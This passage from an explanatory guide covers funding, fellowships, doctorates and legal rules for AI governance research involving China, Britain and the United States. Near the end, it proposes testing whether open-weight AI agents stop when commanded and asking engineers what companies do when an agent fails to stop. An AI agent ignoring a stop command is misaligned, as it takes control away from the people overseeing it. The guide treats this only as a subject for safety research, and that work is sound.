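4. A registered charity receives the money on behalf of any group that can't easily take it directly. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative does this for the Oxford lab, and Rethink Priorities does it for IAPS.

Of the lab's $719,000, $239,000 was a matching pledge, which pays out only as outside donations arrive. The lab would need about $80,000 from other donors to collect all of it if Tallinn gave $3 for each outside dollar, or $478,000 if he gave $0.50. The pledges are partly meant to make groups less dependent on Tallinn.

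The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. It reviews applications in rounds, so a researcher who needs money to attend a dialogue next month would have to find another funder.

### What dependence on a few donors does

Tallinn gave or pledged about 79 per cent of the $1.19 million in the three Oxford grants above. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which gave the rest. A change in his priorities could affect both sources, though the lab may have other income.

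Applicants know which dangers a donor cares about and choose their projects accordingly, so a donor can influence research without asking to see a draft. Extinction from AI may then attract more work than, say, whether Chinese hospitals report laboratory accidents. Short grants also favour quick reports over work that takes years.

Some donors have financial interests in AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Chinese critics could reasonably ask whether researchers who rely on this money would criticise chip controls that help Anthropic. The grants don't suggest a simple commercial motive, though, because the 2025 grant round also included $1.6 million for MIRI, which wants to ban the kind of training that Anthropic does.

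MIRI's grant also shows how few people the field has to choose from. Two of the six recommenders in the main group, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. But the two men didn't steer most of this money to their own organisation. The main group recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, and nearly all the rest came from a separate group that was asked to consider individual freedom.

Critics in Washington have portrayed such funding as an attempt by billionaires to shape AI policy. Politico reported in October 2023 that an organisation backed by Open Philanthropy was paying AI advisers in congressional offices. The Chinese government worries more about foreign influence, and its police supervise foreign charities. Chinese scholars who take American money may have to explain it to their employers, and Americans who take Chinese money may have to declare it to a federal agency.

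Researchers can reduce suspicion by publishing the terms of their grants and keeping the right to publish unwelcome results. Taking money from donors who disagree with one another would do more, because a group could lose one of them and still pay its staff.

### Chinese public money

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main public funder of basic science, including much technical AI research. The Ministry of Science and Technology pays for larger programmes with practical aims. Policy research more often depends on the National Social Science Fund, which is a poor source of money for projects that might embarrass the government because the Communist Party's propaganda department oversees it.

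Foreign researchers can take part in some NSFC programmes. NSFC's *2026 Call for Proposals* (2026) invites international work at China's major scientific facilities. Applicants to its Research Fund for International Scientists need a Chinese host institution. In most joint schemes, however, a Chinese scientist leads the Chinese side and the foreign partner must meet the requirements of a funder at home.

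A British researcher could use the exchange scheme that NSFC runs with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. According to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC-RS, FWO, FNRS, CAS and BRFFR Joint Collaboration and Exchange Program*, the next projects run from January 2027 to December 2028. The Chinese applicant must have earned a doctorate since 2014 and already be working on an NSFC project of at least three years, and the exchange must build on that project. Former colleagues cannot apply together, nor can former students and their supervisors. This restriction spreads money beyond existing friendships, but it also excludes many of the partners who trust each other enough to discuss AI risk.

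NSFC's programme on sustainable development requires more seniority. For its larger projects, the Chinese applicant must hold a senior post and have led an NSFC project of at least three years, according to NYU Shanghai's *Sustainable Development International Cooperation Program 2026 Project*. A doctoral student could join such a team but not lead it.

### Doctorates and supervisors

A full-time doctorate usually takes three or four years in Britain and five or more in the United States. It suits questions that require Chinese sources, archives or technical experiments. A supervisor's published work is a better guide to where to apply than the name of the department. A student interested in verification might approach Robert Trager's group at Oxford, while one studying Chinese technology policy might look at Jeffrey Ding's work at George Washington University. Few supervisors know both Chinese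 politics and machine learning, and many students will therefore need two.

In 2022, Effective Thesis advised students to learn either one global risk or one country well before trying to combine the two, and to prioritize research skills over time abroad. This is sensible for someone choosing a first project, but a student who postpones learning Chinese until after the doctorate will rely on translations throughout the degree.

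Effective Thesis now offers less help on this subject. It says it stopped its own coaching "due to funding constraints", though students can join a waiting list through *Apply for coaching*. Its *Potential supervisors database* was still online in March 2026, but users need a password. The list of funding opportunities in *PhD Funding* had moved to the organisation's old website. Its revised guide to great power coordination mentions neither the database nor the list.

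Effective Thesis now offers individual advice, an eight-week course on choosing a topic, and three-month fellowships with a mentor, each taking up to ten hours a week. Its featured subjects include AI safety and biosecurity but not relations between great powers. A student can still use it to find a mentor on AI, then look for a China specialist independently.

### Fellowships and degrees in China

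Short fellowships let people try the work before committing to a doctorate. The Oxford China Policy Lab runs one for people already at Oxford, with a deadline of 15 November 2025 for the 2026 group (*Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*). GovAI and IAPS accept people from outside universities. The Overseas Young Chinese Forum (OYCF) awards one or two grants per cycle for Chinese and American cultural or policy projects, with a deadline in April 2026.

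| Programme | Length | Who can apply | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford China Policy Lab Fellowship | 3 months, part-time | Oxford graduate students and affiliated researchers | Training, mentoring and a chance to publish |
| GovAI fellowships | About 3 months | People starting or changing careers | Stipend and supervision |
| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship | About 3 months | People from varied professional backgrounds | Stipend and mentoring |
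| OYCF-Stilwell Fellowship | One project | Students, scholars and professionals | $5,000–10,000 |
| Schwarzman Scholars, Tsinghua | 1 year, master's degree | Graduates aged 18 to 28 | Tuition, housing, travel and stipend |
| Yenching Academy, Peking University | 2 years, master's degree, with at least the first year on campus | Graduates, usually aged 25 or younger | Tuition, housing, travel and stipend |

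The University of Pennsylvania also runs a fellowship for rising experts on US–China relations. The fellowship covers six subjects, including national security and science and technology (Opportunities for Youth, 2026). All these programmes have new deadlines for each intake, so people planning for 2027 need to check the current call.

Schwarzman and Yenching teach in English, so a student can complete either degree without learning enough Chinese to read policy documents. Their main value for this field is a year of contact with Chinese classmates and institutions. Chinese students who want to study abroad can apply for the Rhodes Scholarship or the China Oxford Scholarship, both of which Effective Thesis recommended. It also listed joint degrees offered by Tsinghua with Johns Hopkins and by Peking University with Sciences Po in Paris.

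### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* estimates that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on AI coordination between China and the West in 2021. It recommends the career because a newcomer might make a large difference. But it expects the typical person to have little impact, since success requires good judgement and access to the right decision at the right time. Success also depends on the dangers being serious, and on coordination being possible but not certain to happen anyway.

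Its strongest warning is about acting alone. If ten people separately consider contacting a Chinese minister with a badly prepared proposal, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. The resulting embarrassment could make the minister avoid all of them. Consulting experienced people first lowers this risk, but in a small field everyone consults the same people, which can discourage good ideas.

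80,000 Hours also warns that safety work inside a Chinese AI company could mainly help the company build stronger models. A job there makes more sense if the company's leaders already care about safety, because a junior employee is unlikely to change their minds. The same concern applies to American companies, but working at a Chinese one may also limit a person's later career, since Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime are all under American trade restrictions.

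Citizenship matters most for jobs close to government. Time in China or close Chinese contacts can make it harder to get an American security clearance, and Chinese citizens who study abroad for more than six months may lose access to some police and judicial jobs. Foreigners in China have more options in technical work, and in October 2025 the country introduced the K visa for foreign scientists and engineers. Good Chinese is still nearly essential for a career there.

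### China's rules on money, information and travel

Since January 2017, foreign nonprofits have needed permission from the Chinese police to work in mainland China. They can either register an office with the approval of a Chinese sponsor or file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner at least 15 days in advance. A Chinese organisation may not take money for activities from a foreign nonprofit that has done neither. Other rules govern exchanges between universities and between scientific institutes.

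The law does not stop all foreign funding of sensitive subjects. Ford Foundation's *For a series of Track II dialogues and research projects* records a grant from September 2021 to February 2023 to a Beijing organisation. Ford had worked in China for decades and already had an office there. A new donor would find it easier to pay the foreign participants' costs and let a Chinese institution cover its own.

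Information is harder to handle because the legal limits on sharing it are vague. The 2024 revision of China's State Secrets Law added protection for "work secrets", matters that are not state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law covers documents and data related to national security and interests, but does not clearly define the limits of those interests. Researchers can safely discuss a published AI safety standard, but they may not be able to safely discuss an unpublished account of an accident at a state laboratory, even if its author thinks that foreigners need to know about it.

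China's data laws require a government assessment before "important data" leaves the country. Rules issued in March 2024 exempt data generated in academic cooperation if it contains neither important data nor personal information. Interviews and surveys are more difficult, because rules from 2004 bar foreign researchers from running social surveys in China directly. A licensed Chinese agency has to carry out the survey after officials approve it. These rules would probably apply to the survey of Chinese computer scientists that 80,000 Hours proposed.

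The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets or be detained there. This was advice rather than a published ban, and Chinese experts have continued to meet foreigners elsewhere. But many employees of state institutions need their employer's permission to travel, so an organiser can't assume that an invited expert is free to accept. Meetings are therefore often more practical in Singapore or Shanghai than in Washington.

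### American and British rules

A proclamation that President Trump signed in May 2020, and that Biden left in force, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from the United States if they have links to institutions that support China's fusion of civil and military research. Consular officers don't publish a full list of those institutions, so applicants may not know whether they are barred until they apply. Britain has vetted Chinese postgraduates in AI and other sensitive subjects since September 2020.

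American research-security rules apply mainly to people who receive federal research funding. They must disclose foreign posts and funding, and a 2022 law bars members of "malign" foreign recruitment programmes from federally funded projects. Most of these rules don't apply to a privately funded think tank, but its staff may later want federal grants or government jobs, so it is sensible to record every Chinese payment and appointment even when no current rule requires it.

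Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as chips. Under American law, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in the United States can count as exporting it to China. Published information and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish freely are generally exempt. British law has similar exceptions for public information and basic research, but can require a licence for technical help with a Chinese military use. China also restricts exports of some AI technology, including certain speech and recommendation systems.

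These exemptions favour open science over the private exchanges that could be most useful for safety. For example, American and Chinese teams can discuss a published test of whether AI agents obey a command to stop, but an American engineer would need legal advice before explaining an unpublished way to make agents obey it.

### A joint paper, step by step

Suppose a British doctoral student wants to write a paper with a university laboratory in Shanghai. They plan to test whether ten open-weight agents stop when told to, and to interview 20 Chinese engineers about what their companies do when an agent doesn't stop. An American foundation pays the student. The laboratory has no known military links and isn't on an American restricted list.

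| Step | Permission or check | How to make it simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to work together | The British university checks the partner, and the laboratory gets internal approval | Describe the subject and expected results in writing |
| Pay for the tests | The foundation needs Chinese permission if it funds activities in China | Each side pays its own costs |
| Share code | Both sides check export rules, including any conditions on American software | Use public code and models |
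| Interview engineers | Ethics approval in both countries, and probably a licensed survey agency and official approval | Use companies' published documents instead |
| Send interviews to Britain | The engineers' consent, and a check for restricted data | The laboratory removes names and identifying details in China |
| Meet in person | A suitable visa, and the employer's permission for the Chinese co-author | Meet in Singapore or work online |
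| Publish | The laboratory reviews the paper for secrets | Agree beforehand what happens if it objects |

There are far too few engineers for their ordinary personal data to need a government assessment before it leaves China. But an engineer who describes an unreported accident may reveal a company's trade secret or something that officials consider a work secret. The student should therefore ask how companies normally respond to accidents rather than about particular incidents.

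The check on code would matter more if the partner were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is under American trade restrictions. The two sides could still discuss published papers, but sending the academy a controlled American chip or unpublished American technology could require a licence, even if the student never entered the United States.

If each of five separate approvals has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five will is only 59 per cent. The student could avoid most of these approvals by dropping the interviews, testing public models with public code and working online. The British university would still check the partner, and the laboratory would still review the paper.

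That simpler paper would show whether the agents stop on command, but not what Chinese companies do when an agent fails to stop. A student who wants to study the companies' responses should start seeking the approvals in the first year of the doctorate and have the tests ready as a separate paper in case permission never comes.
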